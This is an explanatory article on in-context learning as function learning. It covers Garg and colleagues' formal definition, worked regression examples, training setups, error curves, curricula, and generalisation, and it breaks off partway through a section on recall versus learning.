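# In-context learning as function learning: what the framework formalises and where it falls short

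## What does it mean to treat in-context learning as learning a function?

In-context learning is a model's ability to improve at a task by using information in its prompt, without changing its weights, the numbers that determine its computation. Researchers first described it in large language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Most large language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which the computation at each position combines information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. During pretraining, before the model receives the prompt, an optimiser adjusts the weights over a very large body of text until the model predicts the next token well.

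The function-learning framework treats in-context learning as a statistical problem. The examples in a prompt are samples of an unknown function, and the model has to predict the function's value at a new input.

The prompts that gave rise to the framework are few-shot prompts, which place some solved examples in front of an unsolved one. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI made them famous with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model GPT-3 and showed that larger models make much better use of such examples. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, give a small case:

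maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

A capable model continues with "dog". The two complete pairs are demonstrations, and "chien" is the query. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a prompt with no demonstrations zero-shot and a prompt with one demonstration one-shot. These terms can be confusing because machine learning already had a field called few-shot learning. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on In-context Learning* that methods in that field adapt a model's parameters to the handful of examples, whereas in-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged.

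### A new task, or a pointer to a known one?

Two word pairs in a prompt probably indicate which of a model's existing abilities the user wants, since they are too few to teach it French. In 2022 it was an open question whether all few-shot prompting works this way. Garg and colleagues asked whether models learn new tasks from demonstrations or index into a vast set of tasks already present in the training data.

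The most striking evidence for indexing came from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. Using 12 models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, they replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Scores fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. These averages hide some variation, as random labels lowered one model's score on a financial news dataset by nearly 14 points. Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. Swapping the inputs for unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four configurations they tried, and removing the input-label format eliminated most of the benefit of having demonstrations. They concluded that the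 models were not learning new tasks at test time if learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels, but that they were learning in a broader sense, which includes adapting to the kind of input, the set of labels and the format.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) complicated this picture by testing abstract labels as well as random ones. The abstract-label prompts didn't describe the task, and they replaced the natural labels with numbers, letters or symbols, with a new assignment for each prompt. Recognising the task as sentiment classification isn't enough to determine whether 0 or 1 means positive, so a model has to use the pairing of inputs and labels in the demonstrations. Across 16 classification datasets, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of demonstrations increased, while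 accuracy with abstract labels rose steeply. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with abstract labels as with natural ones.

So large models can learn a mapping they have not seen before, though how new the mapping is remains debatable. A model that already separates positive from negative reviews only needs to learn which symbol goes with which sentiment, and Pan and colleagues concede that this might count as an advanced form of recognition. This problem is hard to avoid with language models because nobody can list the tasks in their training text, and "new" has no firm meaning without such a list.

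### The formal definition

Garg and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the tasks themselves. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), credits them with the first formal definition of in-context learning as a problem of learning functions.

The definition starts from a function class $\mathcal{F}$, which is simply a set of functions. The standard case is the class of linear functions $f(x) = w^\top x$, where the input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, $w$ is a list of $d$ weights, and $w^\top x$ means: multiply matching entries and add up the results. (These weights describe the task. They have nothing to do with the weights of the transformer.) Two probability distributions go with the class. The task distribution $D_{\mathcal{F}}$ governs which function turns up, and the input distribution $D_{\mathcal{X}}$ governs which inputs do. To make a prompt,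 one draws a single function $f$ from $D_{\mathcal{F}}$, draws $k$ inputs and a query independently from $D_{\mathcal{X}}$, and writes down

$$P = (x_1, f(x_1), \ldots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}}).$$

The same $f$ produces every output in the prompt. In the translation example, $f$ would map a French word to its English translation, with "maison" as $x_1$ and "house" as $f(x_1)$.

Now let $M$ be any model that takes in such a prompt, and write $M(P)$ for its prediction. Let $\ell$ be a loss function, a measure of how far a prediction is from the truth, such as the squared difference. The model in-context learns the class $\mathcal{F}$ up to error $\epsilon$, with respect to $(D_{\mathcal{F}}, D_{\mathcal{X}})$, if

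$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\,\ell\big(M(P),\, f(x_{\text{query}})\big)\big] \le \epsilon.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_P$ stands for the average over all prompts that the two distributions can produce, so it averages over the choice of function, demonstrations and query.

The phrase "with respect to" matters because a model can meet the definition under one distribution over a function class and fail it under another. Suppose that $D_{\mathcal{F}}$ is a distribution over linear functions of two variables that puts all its probability on one of them, $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$ (here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two entries of $x$). A model that computes this formula and ignores the demonstrations satisfies the inequality with $\epsilon = 0$, so by the definition it has learned the class of linear functions in context. The same model fails if $D_{\mathcal{F}}$ spreads its probability evenly in all directions. A claim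 that a model has learned a class in context must therefore specify both of the distributions in the definition.

Because the criterion is an average, it also permits large errors on functions that $D_{\mathcal{F}}$ rarely produces, which is why Garg and colleagues speak of learning "most" functions in the class. The value of $\epsilon$ is also only meaningful relative to a baseline. If the inputs and the weights each consist of 20 independent draws from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), a model that always answers 0 has an average squared error of exactly 20, so it learns the class "up to 20" even though it has learned nothing.

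Garg and colleagues define the ability to in-context learn a class of functions as a property of the model $M$ alone, regardless of how it was trained or whether it was trained at all. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that an ordinary textbook procedure for fitting a line therefore also counts as an in-context learner, because it takes a set of examples and returns a prediction for a new input.

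### Pretraining as learning to learn

To obtain a transformer that meets the definition, Garg and colleagues generate prompts in the way just described and train the model on them from scratch, with no text involved. They score the model at every point in the prompt where it could make a prediction. Let $P^i$ be the part of the prompt that holds the first $i$ demonstrations and the next input, $x_{i+1}$. Write $\theta$ for the transformer's weights and $L_i(\theta)$ for the loss on that prefix, that is, the value of $\ell$ when the model predicts $M_\theta(P^i)$ and the truth is $f(x_{i+1})$. Pretraining looks for the $\theta$ that makes

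$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{L_0(\theta) + L_1(\theta) + \cdots + L_k(\theta)}{k+1}\right]$$

as small as possible.

The sum runs from $i = 0$, where the model is given one input and no demonstrations, to $i = k$, where it is given $k$ demonstrations before the input. Each output thus serves first as a target and then as a demonstration for later predictions. Computing these predictions takes little compute because each position in this type of transformer attends only to itself and earlier positions. A single pass through the network therefore produces all $k+1$ predictions, none of which has access to its own answer. Because the loss averages over prefixes, a model must predict well from short prompts as well as long ones to reach a low loss.

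Learning happens here on two timescales. The outer process is pretraining, in which an optimiser changes $\theta$ over many thousands of steps, each with freshly drawn functions. The inner process happens within a single forward pass, where $\theta$ is fixed and only the activations change as the network processes the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent text on deep-learning theory, therefore describes the examples in the prompt as temporary training data. When the task distribution is broad, storing any particular function in $\theta$ is almost useless, because that function will almost never recur. The model instead lowers its loss by learning a procedure that turns demonstrations into predictions, whichever function generated them.

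This arrangement is known as meta-learning, or "learning to learn", which Garg and colleagues trace to work from the late 1980s. Some meta-learning systems learn a rule for updating another model's parameters, while others learn starting parameters that need only a little ordinary training for each new task. The in-context version has no separate update step, since the network receives the examples and the query together and outputs an answer. According to *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, the novelty is that the learning algorithm is itself the solution to an optimisation problem over prompts, rather than a fitting procedure that a statistician writes down.

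That solution need not be a general-purpose learner, because the objective depends only on predictions and different internal procedures can produce good ones. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) reports that models move between memorising, identifying a known task and general learning-to-learn as the number of training tasks or model size increases.

### A worked example with three predictors

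Suppose inputs have two entries and the task is $w = (2, -1)$, so that $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$. The prompt contains the demonstrations $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(0,1) \to -1$, followed by the query $(3,1)$. The correct answer is $2 \cdot 3 - 1 = 5$. Before a good learner has seen both demonstrations, what it should predict depends on the task distribution.

Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors on the demonstrations. After the first demonstration alone, every weight vector of the form $(2, c)$ fits perfectly, and the prediction for the query could be any number $6 + c$. The usual convention is to take the vector with the smallest norm, which is $(2, 0)$ and gives a prediction of 6. Although 6 is wrong, no method could do better on average if the weights come from a standard Gaussian, because the first demonstration gives no information about $c$, which is as likely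 to be positive as negative and averages 0. In general, with fewer demonstrations than dimensions, the best guess uses only the part of $w$ in the directions the demonstrations cover. The second demonstration fixes $c = -1$, and the prediction becomes 5.

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and it is the right tool when the outputs contain random noise. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, write its weight estimate as

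$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the demonstration inputs, $y$ lists their outputs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the value in their experiments, the two demonstrations above give $\hat{w} = (1.6, -0.8)$ and a prediction of 4. That is further from the truth than the answer from least squares, since the outputs in this example happen to be exact. Over many prompts whose outputs do contain such noise, the shrinkage lowers the average error. As $\sigma^2$ goes to zero, ridge regression turns into minimum-norm least squares.

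Both methods are special cases of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest average error that any predictor can reach for a given task distribution. For squared error, this predictor averages the answers that all possible tasks would give to the query, weighting each task by its prior probability and by how well it explains the demonstrations. When the tasks are linear functions with weights drawn from a standard Gaussian and the noise is also Gaussian, the result is ridge regression with the penalty set to the noise variance. Without noise, the result is minimum-norm least squares.

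A different task distribution yields a different optimum. Suppose that pretraining contains only two tasks, equally common: $A = (2,-1)$ and $B = (2,3)$. In the finite case, as Raventós and colleagues show, the relative weight of a candidate task $w^{(i)}$ is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j\big)^2\right),$$

which shrinks rapidly as the candidate's errors on the demonstrations grow. The first demonstration, $(1,0) \to 2$, fits $A$ and $B$ equally well. Task $A$ gives 5 for the query and task $B$ gives 9, so the optimal prediction is 7. The second demonstration all but eliminates $B$.

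| Predictor, for the query (3,1) | No demonstrations | After (1,0) → 2 | After (0,1) → −1 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm least squares | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Ridge regression, noise variance 0.25 | 0 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Bayes-optimal for tasks A and B only, noise variance 0.25 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Each row shows the best possible behaviour for some task distribution. Whether a transformer answers 6, 4.8 or 7 after one demonstration is evidence of which distribution its predictions fit, and such comparisons are a large part of what the framework makes possible. In Garg and colleagues' experiments with noiseless linear functions, the transformer's error was close to that of least squares.

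### Three senses of generalisation

A model generalises when it is accurate on what it has not seen, which in this setup can be several different things.

The query may not appear among the demonstrations. In the example, the demonstrations covered $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the query was $(3,1)$. This is generalisation to new inputs, the usual concern of statistics. Almost every prompt tests it, because inputs from a continuous distribution almost never repeat.

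The model may not have seen the task in pretraining. If the pretraining weight vectors came from a Gaussian, the exact vector $(2,-1)$ almost certainly never occurred, though nearby vectors may have. Accuracy on such a task is generalisation to a new task from the same distribution. The formal definition measures this kind of generalisation whenever the test and pretraining distributions are the same.

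Finally, the prompt may come from a distribution that pretraining never used. The task weights might be three times larger than usual, the inputs might all lie in a narrow region, or the function might not be linear. Garg and colleagues also consider prompts whose query comes from a different distribution than the demonstrations. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies task shifts by sampling training tasks from one part of the task space and testing on the rest. This is the most demanding sense, and *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) uses it to distinguish learning a novel task from recovering one seen in training. The evidence is mixed. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers may perform poorly on such tasks, and that their predictions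 resemble the best fit among the kinds of function used in pretraining.

Which of the last two senses applies can depend on how one describes the pretraining distribution. Raventós and colleagues draw a finite list of tasks from a Gaussian, pretrain on that list alone, and then test on fresh draws from the same Gaussian. The test tasks are outside the pretraining distribution if that distribution is taken to be the list, but they are new tasks of the same kind if it is taken to be the Gaussian. A report that a transformer "generalises to unseen tasks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which sense is meant.

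### Skill learning and skill recognition

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, use "skill" to mean a data generation function, which is a hypothesis about the process that produced the data. Given a few-shot prompt, a model does skill recognition if it selects a function it acquired in pretraining, and skill learning if it infers one that pretraining did not contain. Mao, Liu and colleagues consider this distinction broader and easier to treat mathematically than Pan and colleagues' distinction between task recognition and task learning, which depends on altering the labels of classification problems.

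The two-task predictor from the worked example is a pure case of recognition. If the demonstrations $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(0,1) \to 0.5$ come from a third task, $w = (2, 0.5)$, the right answer for the query $(3,1)$ is 6.5, and least squares finds it. The two-task predictor returns almost exactly 5, since $A$ is the nearer of its two candidates. More demonstrations with varied inputs do not help, because they only raise the weight on $A$.

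Mao and colleagues associate each ability with a body of theory. For recognition, it is an account that Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021, in which a language model infers the hidden concept behind a prompt and continues the text accordingly:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

The function-learning framework describes skill learning. The model learns a class of functions during pretraining, then uses the demonstrations to select one of them, possibly one it has not encountered before.

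This contrast is not absolute, because the integral has the same form as the Bayes-optimal average, with concepts in place of tasks. Averaging over a finite list of tasks gives recognition, while averaging over a Gaussian on all weight vectors gives ridge regression, which can handle unseen vectors. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they describe function learning as Bayesian selection over a wider range of candidates, including unseen functions from the same class. A "new" function in skill learning is therefore only a new member of a familiar class. The distinction is still useful, and *Beyond Prediction* (2026) builds on it by examining which components of a task a model recovers from its demonstrations, and by checking that the demonstrations determine the task uniquely.

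Mao and colleagues claim three benefits for the function-learning framework, all of which arise because the researcher chooses the function class and the distributions. First, the researcher controls the data, and can pretrain on exactly a thousand tasks or add noise of known variance, which is impossible with text from the web. Second, fitting and generalisation become measurable, because the true function is known and, at least for linear tasks, so is the lowest error any method could reach. Third, the researcher can use statistical learning theory, whose standard problem is to minimise average loss given independent draws from a fixed distribution. However, the models in these studies train on a different objective from language models, which train on next-token prediction over text.

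## How are models trained and measured in this setup?

In 2022, Garg and colleagues compared a transformer with the best possible method on linear functions. They also tested it on three harder classes of functions, for which they had to use weaker comparisons. Their model is tiny by present standards, but later studies still follow their design.

### How numbers enter and leave the model

The model uses a small version of the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It has 12 layers with 8 attention heads each, a vector of 256 numbers at every position, and 9.5 million weights. GPT-3 has more than 18,000 times as many weights.

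A language model turns each token into a vector by looking it up in a table. A table can't hold every real number, so Garg and colleagues replace the lookup with a linear map. Each demonstration takes up two positions in the sequence, one for the input $x_i$ and one for the output $f(x_i)$. The input is a list of 20 numbers. The output is a single number, which they pad with 19 zeros to match. A matrix, learned along with the rest of the model, then turns each list into a vector of 256 numbers. At each input position, a dot product with another learned vector turns the model's output into one number, the prediction. The researchers ignore what the model produces at the positions that hold $f(x_i)$.

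Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, use a slightly different layout, which puts inputs and outputs in separate rows:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x_1 & 0 & x_2 & 0 & \cdots & x_N & 0 \\ 0 & y_1 & 0 & y_2 & \cdots & 0 & y_N \end{bmatrix}$$

Each column is one position in the sequence. Other rows hold the position number and mark the column as an input or an output. In both layouts the model works with numerical values rather than digits, which removes one source of error that a language model would face on the same problem.

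Training takes 500,000 steps with 64 fresh prompts per step, so the model trains on 32 million functions in all. Because no prompt repeats, ordinary overfitting is not a concern, and the researchers switch off dropout, a standard safeguard against it. For 20-dimensional linear functions, prompts contain up to 41 input-output pairs, and a run takes about seven hours on a single consumer graphics card.

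### Reading an error curve

Garg and colleagues test the trained model on 1,280 new prompts. They divide the squared error of each prediction by 20 and average the results, so a predictor that always answers 0 scores 1. They then plot this normalised error against the number of demonstrations $k$.

The most important baseline is minimum-norm least squares, the Bayes-optimal predictor here. With fewer than 20 demonstrations it recovers only the part of $w$ that they cover, which on average accounts for a fraction $k/20$ of the squared length of $w$. The expected error is therefore

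$$1 - \frac{k}{20} \quad \text{for } k \le 20,$$

and 0 from then on. The curve is a straight line from 1 down to 0, and no predictor can get below it on average. To the left of 20, the gap between a model's curve and this line is a measure of how much information in the demonstrations the model fails to use. To the right of 20 the demonstrations determine the function completely, so any remaining error is a failure of computation.

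Two cruder baselines are easier for a transformer to compute. The nearest-neighbour method finds the demonstrations whose inputs are closest to the query and averages their outputs. The averaging method estimates the weights as

$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i\, y_i,$$

which approaches the true $w$ as $k$ grows but does so slowly. For Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions its expected normalised error is $21/k$, which is still about 0.5 after 40 demonstrations. In the earlier two-variable example, with demonstrations $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(0,1) \to -1$ and the query $(3,1)$, averaging gives $\hat{w} = (1, -0.5)$ and a prediction of 2.5. The single nearest neighbour gives 2. The correct answer is 5.

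The transformer's curve stays close to the least-squares line at every prompt length. Its error is 0.02 at 20 demonstrations, where least squares reaches 0, and 0.0006 at 40. In the original units, an error of 0.0006 means that predictions typically miss by about 0.11, compared with a typical output size of 4.5. The model therefore does not compute least squares exactly, but it is far more accurate than either crude method. Recalling a similar function from pretraining could not explain this accuracy, since even the best match among 32 million weight vectors would leave an error of about 0.2.

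The horizontal axis of such a plot counts demonstrations as if each were worth the same, and this depends on the inputs being independent. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, analysed linear regression prompts in which nearby inputs resemble one another. When the query is independent of the demonstrations, they found that a prompt with $\ell$ correlated demonstrations works like a shorter prompt with

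$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{\kappa+\rho}\,\ell$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ is the variance of the noise (on a scale where the signal has variance 1) and $\kappa$ is a measure of correlation. To compute $\kappa$, take one demonstration, add up its squared correlations with every input in the prompt's demonstrations, including its own, and then average these totals over all the demonstrations. Independent inputs give $\kappa = 1$ and no reduction. With $\kappa = 2$ and no noise, 40 demonstrations are worth 20. Letey and colleagues derived the formula for a simplified form of attention and for weak correlations, and it also matched their experiments with more realistic architectures. If the query is correlated with the demonstrations as well, the error falls, because the model can exploit the resemblance. Error curves from prompts with different correlations are therefore not directly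 comparable.

### Which function has the model fitted?

An error curve averages over many prompts, each with one query per prompt length. It doesn't show what the model would have predicted for other queries after the same demonstrations. Garg and colleagues therefore hold the demonstrations fixed and vary only the query, which turns the model into an ordinary function of one input:

$$\hat{f}(x) = M\big(x_1, f(x_1), \ldots, x_k, f(x_k), x\big).$$

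One can plot the function the model has fitted to a particular prompt by moving the query along a random direction and recording the predictions. With 20 or 40 demonstrations, the predictions lie close to the true linear function. With 10, they follow a different straight line, given by the component of $w$ in the span of the demonstration inputs. Least squares would produce the same line.

The match holds only over a certain range of query lengths. Inputs made of 20 standard Gaussian numbers nearly all have lengths near 4.5. Doubling the query's length or shrinking it sixteenfold hardly raises the error, and accuracy declines slowly beyond those limits. So the fitted function is close to linear in the region that pretraining covered and becomes less linear outside it.

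The researchers also check the model's gradient. The gradient of $w^\top x$ with respect to $x$ is $w$, so if the model has fitted the right linear function, a small change in the query should change the prediction in proportion to the true weights. Because a transformer is differentiable, they can compute the gradient of its prediction directly. They scale it to length 1 and take its inner product with the target direction, so a value of 1 means perfect alignment. On average over 1,280 prompts, the gradient points almost exactly along the covered part of $w$ for every number of demonstrations, and with 20 or more, the covered part is all of $w$.

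The gradient check compares direction but not length, so it can't detect a model that shrinks all its weight estimates by the same factor. In the two-variable example, ridge regression estimated the weights as $(1.6, -0.8)$ from both demonstrations. That vector points in the same direction as the true weights, $(2, -1)$, so ridge regression would get a perfect score while predicting 4 where least squares predicts 5. The plots of predictions along a line would show this shrinkage as a visibly shallower slope.

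### Harder function classes

Garg and colleagues trained separate transformers on three other function classes, all with 20-dimensional Gaussian inputs. The table gives normalised errors, so a predictor that always outputs 0 has an error of about 1 in every row.

| Function class | Demonstrations | Transformer | Comparison method | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 0.02 | Least squares | 0 |
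| Linear | 40 | 0.0006 | Least squares | 0 |
| 3-sparse linear | 5 | 0.58 | Lasso | 0.62 |
| 3-sparse linear | 10 | 0.09 | Lasso | 0.08 |
| Depth-4 decision trees | 100 | 0.12 | XGBoost | 0.62 |
| Depth-4 decision trees | 100 | 0.12 | XGBoost, given only the signs of the inputs | 0.31 |
| Two-layer ReLU networks | 100 | 0.17 | Same kind of network, trained on the demonstrations | 0.17 |

In a 3-sparse linear function, all but three of the 20 weights are 0. Least squares doesn't use this fact, and its expected error is still 0.5 after 10 demonstrations. Lasso uses it by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most of the weights to exactly 0. Lasso has no closed-form solution and needs an iterative solver, whereas the transformer reaches similar errors in one forward pass.

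The transformer matches Lasso, which is a sensible practical benchmark, but on this class both methods leave most of the information in a short prompt unused. There are 1,140 ways to choose three coordinates out of 20. With four noiseless demonstrations, one could try every choice, and with probability 1 only the correct one would fit all four outputs exactly. The Bayes-optimal error is therefore 0 from four demonstrations onwards, while the transformer still has an error of 0.58 at five.

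The decision trees have 15 internal nodes and 16 leaves. Each internal node checks whether one randomly chosen coordinate is positive to choose a branch, and each leaf holds a random output value. After 100 demonstrations, the transformer has an error of 0.12. Greedy tree learning, the textbook method of choosing one split at a time, has an error of 0.80, and XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up the predictions of many small trees, has an error of 0.62. The researchers tuned both methods. Greedy learning did best when limited to depth 2, although the true trees have depth 4, so 100 examples were too few for it to recover the full structure. Efficient algorithms for learning such trees are poorly understood, and Garg and colleagues suggest that researchers might extract a better one from the trained transformer.

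The ReLU networks compute

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{100} \alpha_i \max(0,\, w_i^\top x),$$

with random $\alpha_i$ and $w_i$. This amounts to 2,100 unknown numbers, far more than 100 demonstrations can pin down. The comparison method trains a fresh network of the same shape on the demonstrations, using 5,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent. It ends with the same error as the transformer, 0.17. The transformer needs no such steps for a new prompt, but its pretraining took 500,000 of them.

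### Why the win over XGBoost is less surprising than it looks

The decision-tree result is the most impressive in the table, but it is also the easiest to misread, because the transformer was trained on millions of prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. Every tree in that distribution had depth 4, splits at exactly 0, split coordinates chosen uniformly and leaf values drawn from the same Gaussian. XGBoost is a general-purpose method with none of these facts built in, and it had only 100 examples to learn from.

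Part of this advantage can be measured. When Garg and colleagues gave the tree methods only the sign of each coordinate, which in effect supplied the fact that splits occur at 0, XGBoost's error halved to 0.31 and greedy learning's fell to 0.50. This one fact about the task distribution accounts for more than half of the original gap between XGBoost and the transformer. No one has measured how much of the rest the other facts would remove.

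Changing only a transformer's pretraining gives a cleaner comparison. Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, pretrained one transformer on all quadratic polynomials in five variables, a family with 21 coefficients. They pretrained another, with identical settings, on a small hidden part of this family, in which every function is a combination of the same two fixed polynomials. They tested both on functions from the hidden part. After four demonstrations, the mean squared error was 0.078 for the transformer pretrained on the hidden part, 0.667 for the one pretrained on the full family, and 0.677 for ridge regression on all 21 coefficients.

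The transformer's large advantage over ridge regression came from the match between pretraining and test. With broader pretraining, the same architecture did no better than ridge regression at four demonstrations and much worse with more. At 20 demonstrations, its error was 0.267, compared with 0.038 for ridge regression and 0.016 for the transformer with matched pretraining. Shi and colleagues interpret this to mean that pretraining stores the structure the tasks share, so the prompt is only needed to locate the new task within it. For the decision trees, the corresponding test would compare XGBoost with a transformer pretrained on a much wider range of functions.

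Another way to avoid an unfair comparison is to choose a complex function class for which the optimal predictor is still known. Guo and colleagues pass the inputs through a fixed neural network, then draw a new linear function of the network's outputs for each prompt, with Gaussian weights and noise. The relation between input and output is nonlinear, but the Bayes-optimal predictor is ridge regression on the transformed inputs. Small transformers came close to this optimum. Because the network never changes, the transformer can store it during pretraining and needs the demonstrations only to infer the linear function. Coming close to the optimum is stronger evidence of good performance than beating XGBoost, because the optimal predictor uses full knowledge of the task distribution.

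### The plateau and the curriculum

Garg and colleagues found that when the problem is large, the loss of these models barely moves for a long initial period of training and then drops sharply. For 10-dimensional linear functions, this plateau almost disappears. In higher dimensions it tends to be longer, and its length varies considerably between runs that differ only in their random seed. In 30 dimensions, one of three runs was still on the plateau after 500,000 steps, and in 50 dimensions all three were.

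To speed up training, the study used a curriculum, starting with easy problems and making them harder. At first, all but five coordinates of every input are 0, and each prompt has 11 input-output pairs. Every 2,000 steps, one more coordinate can be nonzero and the prompt gains two pairs. For 20-dimensional functions, training reaches the full problem after 30,000 steps, a small part of the whole run. With this schedule, training was often about four times faster in 20 or more dimensions, and the 50-dimensional runs came close to the optimal loss. The loss jumps each time the problem becomes harder, so it can trend upwards even while the model is improving.

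In 20 dimensions, where training also works without the curriculum, final accuracy was about the same with or without it. The curriculum thus mainly affects whether and when training succeeds. Someone who trained on 50-dimensional functions without a curriculum and stopped at 500,000 steps might wrongly conclude that this transformer cannot learn the class.

Mixing function classes can help in a similar way. In *How does Multi-Task Training Affect Transformer In-Context Capabilities?*, Bhasin, Ossowski and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on linear, quadratic and cubic functions of $w^\top x$. Their most successful schedule used linear functions for the first third of training, an equal mix of linear and quadratic for the second, and an equal mix of all three for the last. Three of five models trained this way converged on quadratic functions, while none of the five trained on quadratic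 functions alone did. Convergence here means a normalised error below 1, which is a lenient threshold. The mixed schedule also did as well as training on cubic functions alone, even though cubic functions made up only a ninth of it. Moving from one class to the next without mixing in the earlier ones worked much worse, probably because the models lost what they had learned.

Researchers only partly understand what happens during the plateau. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) examined small transformers on algorithmic problems, such as computing sums over a moving window, and found that their attention patterns improve gradually well before the loss drops. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, studied why training on several classes at once shortens the plateau, an effect that Kim and colleagues had reported in 2025.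 They first reproduced the effect in a GPT-2 model with linear, sparse linear and leaky-ReLU functions. The model escaped the plateau sooner when trained on these classes jointly than when trained on any one alone.

They then proved a version of the effect for a much simpler model, a single layer of attention without softmax. Its tasks are linear functions from two groups, whose weight vectors lie in partly overlapping subspaces. Training starts with a slow phase, the plateau, in which the model learns the directions that both groups share. It then quickly learns the directions specific to each group. The time to converge depends mostly on the number of shared directions. Diversity helps in this model because the shared directions come up in every prompt. The proof covers only this simplified case, but the same mixture of tasks also shortened the plateau in GPT-2.

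### Model size, dimension and the number of demonstrations

Garg and colleagues also trained smaller transformers, with 0.2 million and 1.2 million weights, on linear functions in 10 to 50 dimensions. To keep the comparison fair, they measured each model after twice as many demonstrations as dimensions. Error fell with model size and rose with dimension. The larger models had more layers, wider vectors and more attention heads, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences reduced the error.

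Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analyse depth and width separately in a theoretical model built from linear attention. When inputs and task weights have no preferred direction, as in the experiments of Garg and colleagues, extra depth helps only if the prompt is short. When the shape of the input distribution changes from prompt to prompt, depth helps a lot at any prompt length. So how much a larger model helps depends on the distribution as well as the function class.

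In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) tested how the dimension $d$ (50 to 1,000), the number of demonstrations $N$ (5 to 80) and the number of tasks per training step (50 to 2,000) affect in-context learning on a classification problem. Each task has a centre $\mu$, a random vector of length $R$. Inputs labelled $+1$ scatter around $\mu$ and those labelled $-1$ around $-\mu$, with standard Gaussian noise in every coordinate.

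More demonstrations and more tasks mainly raised accuracy early in training. In 500 dimensions, accuracy on new tasks began at about 0.75 with five demonstrations and 0.98 with 80, but the runs with five reached 0.99 within 20 steps. Accuracy began at 0.56 with 50 tasks per step and 0.98 with 2,000, and both settings soon reached 1. Higher dimension slowed training when $R$ stayed fixed. When $R$ grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, higher dimensions did better, with accuracy stalling near 0.95 in 50 dimensions and reaching 1 in 1,000.

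Chandrupatla and colleagues describe the stall at 0.95 as a struggle to generalise to new points. A short calculation suggests otherwise. The natural estimate of $\mu$ is the average of the demonstration inputs, each multiplied by its label, and the noise in this average has a squared length of about $d/N$. The best possible classifier compares the query with this estimate, and its accuracy is roughly

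$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\sqrt{R^2 + d/N}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $z$. In the 50-dimensional case, $R$ is 2.12 and $N$ is 20, which gives about 0.955. The model had therefore reached the limit that the data allowed.

Dimension alone determines how many demonstrations a learner needs in the noiseless linear experiments, but difficulty in this study's noisy classification problem depends on the strength of the signal relative to $d/N$, so a problem in 1,000 dimensions can be easier than one in 50. The sweep is less informative about pretraining, because every step used freshly drawn tasks and "number of tasks" here means the batch size, not how many distinct tasks a model needs. The main model is also much simpler than a transformer. It has a single trained matrix, and the label-weighted average is built into its design. Garg and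 colleagues used essentially the same average as one of their crude baselines, but on this classification problem it is all that an optimal learner needs from the demonstrations.

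## Does the model learn new functions or recall the ones it was trained on?

A transformer that accurately predicts a new linear function might have learned a general fitting procedure in pretraining, or it might select the best match for the prompt from functions it stored during pretraining. Garg and colleagues argued against storage with a calculation and an experiment.

For the calculation, suppose the model had kept every weight vector from pretraining in a set $S$, and could always pick the one closest to the true vector $w_*$. In $d$ dimensions its average normalised error would be

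$$\mathbb{E}_{w_*}\left[\min_{w \in S} \frac{\lVert w - w_* \rVert^2}{d}\right].$$

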